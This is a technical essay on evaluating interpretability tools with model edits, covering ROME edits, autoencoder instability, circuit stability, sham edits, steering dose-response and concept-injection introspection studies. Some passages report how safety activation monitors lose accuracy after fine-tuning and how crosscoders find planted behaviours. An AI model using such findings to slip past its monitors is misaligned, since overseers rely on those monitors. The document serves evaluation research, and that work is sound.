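Huang and colleagues link both results to the facts' keys, whose overlap determines how far a ROME edit spreads. Their evidence for this link is also correlational. Moderate closeness between keys went with more of the wanted changes. When the keys were very close, those changes could become rarer again, because one matrix cannot easily return quite different values for nearly identical keys. The other facts were disturbed more as closeness increased, and most where those facts were crowded together.

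Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, first lists the facts that should change and those that should not, then plans the new values for all the changing facts together. One penalty discourages very different values for similar keys, and another restricts changes whose keys are close to those of protected facts. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, the method doesn't make the edit. On GPT-J, its accuracy was 67.3 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 62.4 for the best rival, and 65.6 per cent on relation specificity, compared with 56.2. The edit to the target fact itself succeeded slightly less often, in 96.3 per cent of cases compared with 99.2.

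This gives a tester cleaner edits, but about a third of the facts on each side still come out wrong. The edit also targets the implied facts in the plan, so their success shows that the engineer wrote several facts into the model, not that one fact spread to the others. Huang and colleagues suggest holding some implied facts back as a stronger test. The lists can also be wrong. In an audit of 200 edits from RippleEdits, 95.1 per cent of the facts listed as needing to change did need to.

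### Using one internal tool to grade another

GradSim and CLaRE are interpretability tools, so using them to determine which facts have changed would be circular. Suppose a tester labels every fact with a CLaRE similarity above 0.7 as affected, then grades a probe that reads the same layer. The probe could score well because it responds to the same similarity between activations. On the Danish edit, both CLaRE and the probe would flag Stockholm, and the tester would record a success even though the model's answer had barely changed.

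Similarity scores can still help a tester choose the questions. The tester might take half of the candidates for unaffected facts from those with high similarity to the edited fact, where false alarms are most likely, and half from those with low similarity. The model's behaviour should then determine whether each fact is labelled as affected.

### Scoring with unsettled items

To label an implied fact, the tester can ask about it in ten different wordings before the edit and keep it only if the model reliably gives the old answer. After the edit, the tester asks again and labels the fact "changed" if at least nine of the ten replies agree on a new answer, "unchanged" if at least nine repeat the old one, and "unsettled" otherwise. Non-answers count towards neither nine. A new answer counts as a change even if it doesn't follow logically from the edit, because the label describes how the model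 behaves.

Suppose an edit has 100 implied facts, of which 25 are unsettled, and the tool is right on 60 of the other 75. Its accuracy on the settled facts is 80 per cent, but that describes all 100 only if the tool does equally well on the unsettled ones, which are probably harder. Without that assumption, the tool may be wrong on all 25 or right on all 25:

lowest accuracy = 60/100 = 60 per cent

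highest accuracy = (60 + 25)/100 = 85 per cent

The tester should publish this range, because dropping the unsettled facts would hide the uncertainty, and counting them as errors would attribute the model's inconsistency to the tool.

The range also allows a comparison with a tool that reasons about the edit without examining the model, and so reports a change on all 100 implied facts. If 45 of the 75 settled facts changed, this tool is right on those 45, and its accuracy lies between 45 and 70 per cent. That range overlaps with the first tool's, but we can still tell which tool is better if their reports agree on enough of the 25 unsettled facts. Suppose the first tool reports "unchanged" on 10 of these and "changed" on the other 15. The reasoning tool also reports "changed" on those 15, so only the remaining 10 can alter the first tool's lead of 15 correct reports on the settled facts.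 Its overall lead is therefore between 5 and 25.

### When the behavioural test is wrong

These bounds assume that the 75 settled labels are correct. If up to five could be wrong, the tool may have been right on 55 to 65 of the settled facts, and the bounds widen to 55 and 90 per cent.

Some common tests produce far more errors than that. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions that researchers use to check whether unrelated facts have survived an edit. Only about 33 per cent of its answers agreed with the dataset. Of those, only 0.5 per cent passed a test that required the exact expected wording, under which "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A tester who relied on these expected answers would record damage even when no edit had been made.

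Another common test, teacher forcing, is too lenient. The tester supplies the correct beginning of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next token. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited model scored 40.6 per cent on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 per cent on those where it did not, so the test barely distinguishes the two groups. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that measured success fell for every editing method once the models had to write whole answers unaided. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit. This needs no answer key, but a shift in the predictions doesn't by itself show that the answer has changed.

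Answer keys can also become wrong when several edits apply at once, because an edit made for one question can change the correct answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that this had happened to 998 questions in a popular set of 3,000 multi-step questions.

The label can also depend on how the tester asks. In *MQuAKE* (2023), which introduced those questions, edited models did substantially better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately. A model might answer "France" when asked directly for the Eiffel Tower's country, but "Italy" if it first generates the tower's edited location, Rome. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. If the model correctly places the tower in Rome and Rome in Italy but still answers "France" to the combined question,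 it has failed to combine the two facts. The correct report then depends on whether the tool is meant to list the facts or predict the answer, and the tester should question the model accordingly.

Mistaken labels do the most harm when the tool makes the same mistakes. A tool that only reads the model's immediate answers will match every label based on those answers, including the wrong ones, and can outscore a tool that correctly describes what the model has stored. Behavioural tests of any kind measure only output. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that they cannot verify whether new knowledge has replaced the old inside the model, and edits often only suppress an old fact. To estimate how many labels are wrong, a tester can recheck a random sample of the settled facts with longer conversations and step-by-step questions, then widen the published range to match.

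## How much does a tool's report vary when nothing has been edited?

An interpretability tool can return different reports on the same model. A tester needs to know how large these differences usually are before setting the threshold τ and attributing a change in the report to an edit.

A tool's report varies for four main reasons. Training a tool such as a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so the report depends on the random seed. It also depends on the sample of inputs and on settings the analyst chooses, such as what replaces an ablated activation. Finally, refitting the tool after an edit can change its report even if the edit did nothing relevant.

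### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order but with different seeds, to isolate the effect of the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions the features represent and for the weights that decide when they are active. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30 per cent of the features met this threshold. For an MLP in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 42 per cent did.

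Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

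Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, though the researchers compared only the features' directions and used a smaller dictionary than the one for Llama. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Switching off unstable features had little effect on the rebuilt activations or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

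Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper and use either pair to describe every point on it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

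A tester who refits an autoencoder can therefore compare the regions that groups of features span, or consider only features that reappear across seeds. The second option might discard the feature that the edit should change, because unstable features are active on fewer tokens than stable ones, and a feature for one edited fact would also be rarely active. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of its features, had almost no unstable features in the same study. But with a similar number of features active at once, it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the main type.

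### The sample of prompts

Circuit-discovery tools typically score each connection in a model on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts. They used edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2, with three tasks. For each, they drew 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means picking prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed, and reran the whole procedure.

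The average overlap between two circuits found on bootstrapped datasets (the connections in both, divided by the connections in either) was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, and generating fresh datasets gave 0.79. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because a bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct prompts in the original. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap runs.

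The scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the measured effect of intervening on a connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which only estimates this effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves an error of about 10 per cent in each score, enough to change the order of connections near the cut-off. Using the same prompts before and after an edit removes much of this noise, but the tester should still repeat the test with other prompts.

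### The analyst's settings

In one comparison, Méloux and colleagues got two almost entirely different circuits for the same task in Llama 3.2 by changing how they combined scores across prompts and what they put in place of an ablated activation. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this check could not show which was better.

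In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would describe a model the same way in the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale varied seven settings at once, using only options from published software, and applied all 15,840 combinations to GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

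Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 per cent of the total, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, with 28 per cent, attributed it to late layers. Fixing any single setting helped only a little:

| Setting held fixed | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 59.4% |
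| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent, but a circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of the total. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the circuits carry some information about the model. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

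The tester can use the same settings before and after an edit, so that a change in settings doesn't cause a difference in the tool's report. But a tool might track edits under one combination of settings and miss them under another, so the tester should choose the settings before seeing any results and repeat the whole test with several reasonable alternatives.

### Certified circuits

One remedy is to keep only the components that a discovery tool selects consistently. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes examples from a dataset at random, runs any discovery tool on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote on whether each component belongs in the circuit. In the main experiments on images, each example had a 60 per cent chance of deletion, and more than 95 per cent of the votes had to agree for a component to count as in or out of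 the circuit. Otherwise the method left it undecided.

The votes also give a guarantee. Suppose that someone changes r examples in the dataset and that each example has a probability p of deletion. With probability pʳ, a random deletion removes every changed example, and what remains is the same as before. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above a share t keeps its majority as long as t − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

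r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59 but leaves the discovery tool with only 1 per cent of the data in each run.

Anani and colleagues state that a component's verdict cannot change within this limit, but the argument above guarantees only a majority of the votes for that verdict. Suppose a discovery tool always includes a component unless one particular prompt is present. Adding that prompt cuts the component's share of the votes from 100 to 60 per cent, so its verdict changes from "in" to "undecided".

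On ordinary photographs, certified circuits in an image classifier were 95 per cent accurate with about a third of the components. Standard circuits were 83 per cent accurate with 70 per cent of the components, and the full network was 78 per cent accurate. Each circuit was for a single class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on pictures of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would therefore have scored 100 per cent. The GPT-2 results are easier to interpret. On a task about choosing a later year, certified circuits matched the accuracy of standard ones with 75 per cent fewer connections.

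Because the method reuses calculations, 1,000 runs take about 2.4 times as long as one. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the analyst's settings. To use the method in an edit test, the tester would certify circuits separately on the original and edited models, compare the components that have a definite verdict on both, and publish how many were undecided.

### Freezing or refitting the tool

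A frozen tool avoids the noise of a second training run, but it may be inaccurate on the edited model. Fine-tuning can shift the activations so that a probe no longer fits them, even if the model still represents the same information.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and measured the same probes' AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, but in only 2 per cent after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models. These typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so the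 updated models usually still contained the information.

The size of the drop did not simply follow what the fine-tuning taught. Some adapters trained the models to refuse unsafe requests, but the refusal probes were the most stable of the four, with large drops in 8 per cent of cases across all updates, compared with 57 per cent for the personal information probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses of 8 to 10 points out of 100 on another model after fine-tuning on refusals.

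Frozen autoencoders can be even more sensitive. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), a small Gemma model learned one of four tasks. After it learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its activations at a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original ones, but the autoencoder's feature activations had a similarity of only 0.56. Thresholds may explain part of this gap. If a feature switches on at 1.00, a fall in its input from 1.02 to 0.98 changes its output from 1.02 to zero.

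Other edits do less damage. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses an autoencoder to guide reinforcement learning, reports that after training the frozen autoencoder still rebuilt activations well and its most active features had changed little. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a frozen autoencoder to a Gemma model after deleting half of the model's weights. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 1.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent with one pruning method and to 7.7 per cent with another. A tester should therefore check how well a frozen autoencoder rebuilds the edited model's activations on unaffected items. If the error has risen sharply, changes in the autoencoder's features may come from the poor fit.

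Refitting adds more noise with some tools than with others. A probe based on logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so refitting it on the same examples adds little noise. An autoencoder refitted with only the seed changed may lose most of its features. Using the same seed for both fits might help. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed explains why other researchers matched features well across layers of Gemma 2. It is safer to fit several autoencoders to each model and check whether those for different models differ more than those for the same model.

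As a compromise, Duan also learned a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the original ones, then applied the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any labelled examples. In an edit test, such a map could also cancel the change the tester wants to detect, so the tester should fit it only on items the edit doesn't affect.

### Crosscoders and a test on identical models

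A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries, because researchers train a single dictionary on both models. Each feature has one activation but two directions, d₁ for rebuilding the first model's activations and d₂ for the second's. The relative size of the directions indicates which model the feature belongs to:

R = |d₁| / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests that only one does.

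A crosscoder can still find differences that aren't real. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that these methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The training objective can also distort the comparison. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a shared feature counts twice because it helps to rebuild both models' activations, while a feature of only one model is included in the dictionary mainly if it is active more often. Features that belong to one model may therefore seem unusually active just because the less active ones were left out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model's own features, which makes them easier to find but means the analyst sets their number in advance.

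Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try harder to find small differences. They reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They tested it mainly on models with planted behaviours. To check that it would not invent differences, they also trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every value of R for the reserved features was between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed their further checks, such as steering the model.

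This control is useful but easy to pass, because the copies' activations are always identical. It doesn't show what the crosscoder would find after fine-tuning on neutral text. For one model with a planted behaviour, Kassem and colleagues give the highest relative size as 52.5, which must be a percentage because R cannot exceed 1. That value, 0.525, is further from 0.5 than any from the identical copies, but neutral fine-tuning might produce values that high too.

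### Sham edits

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this kind of control can matter when researchers edit prompts. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9 per cent of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1 per cent of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts, matching each paraphrase to the number of words the original edit had changed. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about 6. The same method did detect gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the control does not hide every real effect.

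The equivalent for a model is a sham edit, which should match the real edit in size but not in effect. There are three practical versions:

- **Neutral fine-tuning** trains the model for as many steps as the real edit, on ordinary text or on documents that state true facts. This matters because Chopra found that every one of the four tasks also altered features unrelated to it.
- **A random update** adds random numbers to the same weights. Matching the size of the weight change is not enough. In GPT-2 XL the keys that ROME uses have 6,400 entries, and a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of only about 1/80 to any one of them, so the update would barely affect the edited subject. The tester should match the size of the change in activations instead.
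- **Rewriting a fact to its present value** runs the whole editing method with the old answer, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. It resembles a real fact edit most closely, but the method may change very little if the model is already confident of the answer, so the tester should check the size here too.

Sham edits are especially important for frozen tools with no randomness. Repeat runs of such a tool on the same prompts give identical results, so even the smallest disturbance looks like a real effect when compared with them.

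### Comparing real edits with sham edits

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tool repeatedly on the unedited model, with new seeds and new samples of prompts, and measure how much the reports differ.
2. Make a sham edit for each planned real edit, each time starting from a fresh copy of the model, and run the tool.
3. Make the real edits in the same way, with the same settings and prompts.
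4. Test whether the real edits change the report more than their shams do.

Suppose the reports from repeat runs differ by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Reports after eight real edits differ from the original by an average of 0.31, and reports after eight sham edits differ by an average of 0.29. The average for the real edits is nearly three standard deviations above the average for repeat runs, which would look like a clear result without the sham edits. But disturbing the model in any way accounts for 0.09 of the 0.11 increase, so only 0.02 could come from the content of the edits.

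A paired permutation test shows whether chance could explain the remaining 0.02. For each fact, the tester subtracts the distance after the sham edit from the distance after the real one. Suppose the eight differences are 0.05, −0.02, 0.04, 0.01, −0.03, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. If the content of an edit makes no difference to the tool, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs, and 19 of them give an average of 0.02 or more. The p-value is therefore 19/256, or about 0.07, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. With only four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is also above the limit.

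Averaging over the whole report can also hide a small edit's effect, since an average difference of 0.02 across 100 scores could come from a change of 0.20 in 10 of them. The tester should therefore subtract the average change on the unaffected items from the average change on the affected ones, do the same for the sham edit using the same two lists, and apply the permutation test to the results.

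The unit in this test is the edit and not the prompt. With 100 prompts for each of eight edits, a tester might be tempted to treat the results as 800 independent measurements. But all 100 prompts run on the same edited weights, so an accidental side effect of one edit can appear in all of them. If the results for two prompts under the same edit have a correlation of 0.2, the 800 measurements carry about as much information as 38 independent ones:

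800 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 38

Yang and colleagues could use prompts as their unit because each prompt had its own edit. Repeating an edit with a new seed can also change the result. When Duan trained three safety adapters that differed only in their seed, the typical change in the probes' AUC varied by up to 0.024. Testing whether a tool will track a new edit therefore requires more edits, since adding prompts only makes the measurement of each existing edit more precise.

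## Should a tool's report grow with the strength of the edit?

A tester can make the same edit at several strengths, called doses, and check whether the tool's report changes in step with them. A tool can easily pass a single before-and-after comparison by luck, because a score that moves at random goes in the right direction half the time. With six doses, including zero, a random score has only a 1 in 720 chance of rising at every step, because six scores can fall in 720 different orders.

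Larger doses usually disturb the model more, so a tool whose score grows with any disturbance will put all six reports in the right order every time, without luck. Six doses of one edit also count as only one edit, because a side effect of that edit can grow along with the intended effect.

### Setting the dose

When an edit changes the weights, the tester can move part of the way from the original weights θ₀ to the edited weights θ₁:

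θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

This gives the original model at α = 0 and the edited one at α = 1. A ROME edit makes one matrix W return a new value v* for the key k*. With interpolation, the matrix returns

W(α)k* = Wk* + α(v* − Wk*)

so the value moves in a straight line from the old one to the new one. For a LoRA adapter, the tester uses W + αBA. This is the same interpolation, because BA is the whole difference between the two models. The factor α must multiply the product, since halving both A and B would leave only a quarter of the dose.

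Steering adds a vector v to an activation h, and the coefficient α in h + αv sets the strength of the edit. The same α can be a large change in one layer and a small one in another, because activations are longer in some layers than in others. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, therefore scale v to a length of 1 and multiply it by the median length of the activations in the layer they steer. With α = 4, they add a vector four times as long as a typical activation in that layer. They caution that edits of the same relative size may still disrupt different models by different amounts, for example models from different stages of training.

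In narrow fine-tuning, the tester can vary the strength of the edit by changing the share of training examples that show the behaviour, with neutral examples making up the rest. Each share needs its own training run, so the models also differ by chance, and the tester needs to average over several runs per share.

### Why a straight line is the wrong expectation

A model's behaviour may change suddenly even if an edit moves its activations in a straight line. Suppose an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the gap (the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris") rises evenly from −20 at α = 0 to 20 at α = 1. If these are the only two answers, the probability of "Rome" is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). That probability rises from 2 per cent at α = 0.4 to 98 per cent at α = 0.6 and hardly changes outside that range, so the response has a threshold and a ceiling.

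A response can also reverse. Take a neuron without a ReLU that has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight u, so that it multiplies its input by wu. Reversing the sign of both weights leaves wu unchanged, but interpolating between the two versions gives

(1 − 2α)w · (1 − 2α)u = (1 − 2α)²wu

The neuron's contribution falls to zero at α = 0.5 and returns to normal at α = 1. An edit that changes nothing at full strength can therefore break the model at half strength, so the tester has to measure behaviour at every strength.

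Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found several response shapes in one model. Yap built steering vectors for five traits and applied them to Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, while it worked on 50 tasks with tools such as web search, code execution and a tool for asking the user a question. The vector for autonomy had these effects:

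| α | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Independent action rose, levelled off and then collapsed, which Yap calls an inverted U. The vector for deference gave a similar curve. For persistence and risk-taking, Yap describes pure suppression, in which the model asked fewer questions but did not replace them with other actions. The remaining trait, eagerness to use tools, showed what Yap calls a phase transition. The share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 per cent by α = 2, then fell to 26 per cent at α = 3.

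Each of these shapes is based on a handful of doses and depends on the measure. For the tool-use vector, the average number of tool calls other than questions rose at every dose, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00, so that measure shows no reversal. A poor measure can also hide a collapse. One of Yap's measures counts a task as autonomous if the model asks the user nothing, and by that definition the model was autonomous on every task at α = 5, where it did nothing at all.

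Summarising such a curve in one number can reverse the conclusion. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the effect of steering a model in ordinary chat with the effect when the same model works as an agent. Researchers often divide the agent effect by the chat effect to describe the model as amplifying or weakening the steering. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. That model's two curves had almost the same ceiling, but it reached the halfway point at a dose of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. The ratio was therefore small at low doses, where the agent had barely begun to respond, and close to 1 at high doses, where both responses were nearly complete. A single slope has the same weakness, because it describes the whole curve only if the response is proportional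 to the dose.

Pinto recommends comparing the halfway doses instead, but a collapse can make these unreliable too. In one OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, where its output had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the halfway point at 37, beyond the peak, which suggested that the agent needed a dose 20 units higher than in chat. Reading the halfway point directly from the data suggested that it needed a dose 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded the case.

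### Plotting the report against behaviour

A tester should plot the tool's report twice, once against α and once against the model's measured behaviour at each dose. The first plot shows whether the report follows the size of the edit, and the second whether it follows the edit's effect. To put different behaviours on one scale, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, measures progress from a starting value to a target:

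progress = (M(α) − M_source) / (M_target − M_source)

Here M is the average of a score for the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. Progress is 0 at the starting value of M and 1 at the target.

Zhang also uses Spearman's rank correlation to check whether progress increases with the dose. If no two values are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of doses and d is the difference between a dose's rank and the rank of its response. Curves of any shape score 1 as long as they always rise. In Yap's autonomy series, the number of other tool calls at the first four doses ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, which gives ρ = 0.8. Adding the collapsed dose, α = 5, brings it down to −0.1.

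A monotone fit, also called isotonic regression, finds the never-falling curve closest to the points in squared distance. It keeps values that already rise and averages neighbours that are out of order. For the first four doses in the same series, it returns 0.30, 0.88, 2.01 and 2.01. Adding the fifth dose changes the fit to 0.30, 0.88, 1.34, 1.34 and 1.34, which makes the collapse look like a harmless plateau. The tester should decide in advance how much incoherent output to tolerate, and fit only the doses that stay below that limit.

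### Early detection or a measure of disturbance?

Consider an invented series for the Eiffel Tower edit, with the logits described above. Two tools score how strongly the model links the tower to Rome:

| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are "Rome" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool A | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
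| Tool B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Both tools' reports have a rank correlation of 1 with α, and both are about halfway at α = 0.5. Ordinary correlation, which measures closeness to a straight line, distinguishes them. Tool A's report has a correlation of 1.00 with α and 0.89 with the share of answers, while Tool B's has a correlation of 0.89 with α and 1.00 with the share of answers. Tool B's report follows the behaviour, but the tool might do this by reading the answers.

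Tool A's score is already 0.41 when the model still answers "Paris" 98 per cent of the time. The tool may be detecting the new fact before the answer changes, since the logit of "Rome" rises throughout. Or it may only be measuring how far the edit has moved the activations. Plotting the score against the logits can't distinguish these explanations, because the logit gap and the movement of the activations both increase linearly with the strength of the edit.

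The tester needs edits in which the two come apart, such as a sham edit that moves the activations just as far at every dose. Here are two possible outcomes for Tool A:

| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after sham, if A measures disturbance | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Score after sham, if A detects the new fact | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

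The content of the edit accounts for at most 0.03 of the score at any dose in the first outcome, and for nearly all of it in the second. Editing other facts provides a further check. Some edits will change the model's answer at α = 0.3 and others only at 0.8, even if they disturb the activations equally. At the same dose, a tool that detects facts early should give higher scores to the edits that are closer to changing the answer.

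### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

Concept injection experiments show that a false dose response can look convincing. They steer the model with a vector for a concept, such as "bread", and ask it a question about its activations. The steering is the edit, and the model's answer is the tool under test.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed each vector by recording a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Models usually missed weak injections,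 did best at strengths 2 and 4, and at higher strengths rambled about the concept or produced garbled text.

A rise in "yes" answers would mean little if steering made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. So Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The result was different in a smaller model, where a general lean towards "yes" explained the entire rise in detection accuracy. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths, and measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". With injections at the earliest layer, detection accuracy, adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", rose from 59.5 per cent at strength 1 to 97.3 per cent at strength 5. But at strength 5 the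 logit difference had risen by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 settings, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999.

The adjustment also makes the model's performance look better than it was. Without an injection the logit difference was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 still leaves "no" ahead on average. The lean toward "yes" appeared only when vectors were injected in early layers; from the eighth layer on, injecting a vector made "yes" slightly less likely on average. *Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) found the same match between detection and control questions in Mistral 22B and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) suggests that larger models may not have this problem, which would explain Lindsey's result.

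A model with a yes-bias can still have information about the injection. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama which of ten sentences had received the vector, so a bias towards "yes" could not help it, and it was right up to 88 per cent of the time. It could also pick the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83 per cent accuracy. However, the trace of an injection may be very easy to find. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, and in a network with random weights it was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

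### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over strengths, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections at the best layer and Llama detected 32 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials and Llama in at most 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever the vector represented. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is largely independent of content, and that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is.

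They found little lean towards "yes" on plain factual questions, but more on questions framed like the original one. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. Even at the layers where its reports about itself stood out, it answered "yes" in 16 per cent of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A control question on an unrelated subject can therefore miss a bias that depends on how the experiment's question is worded.

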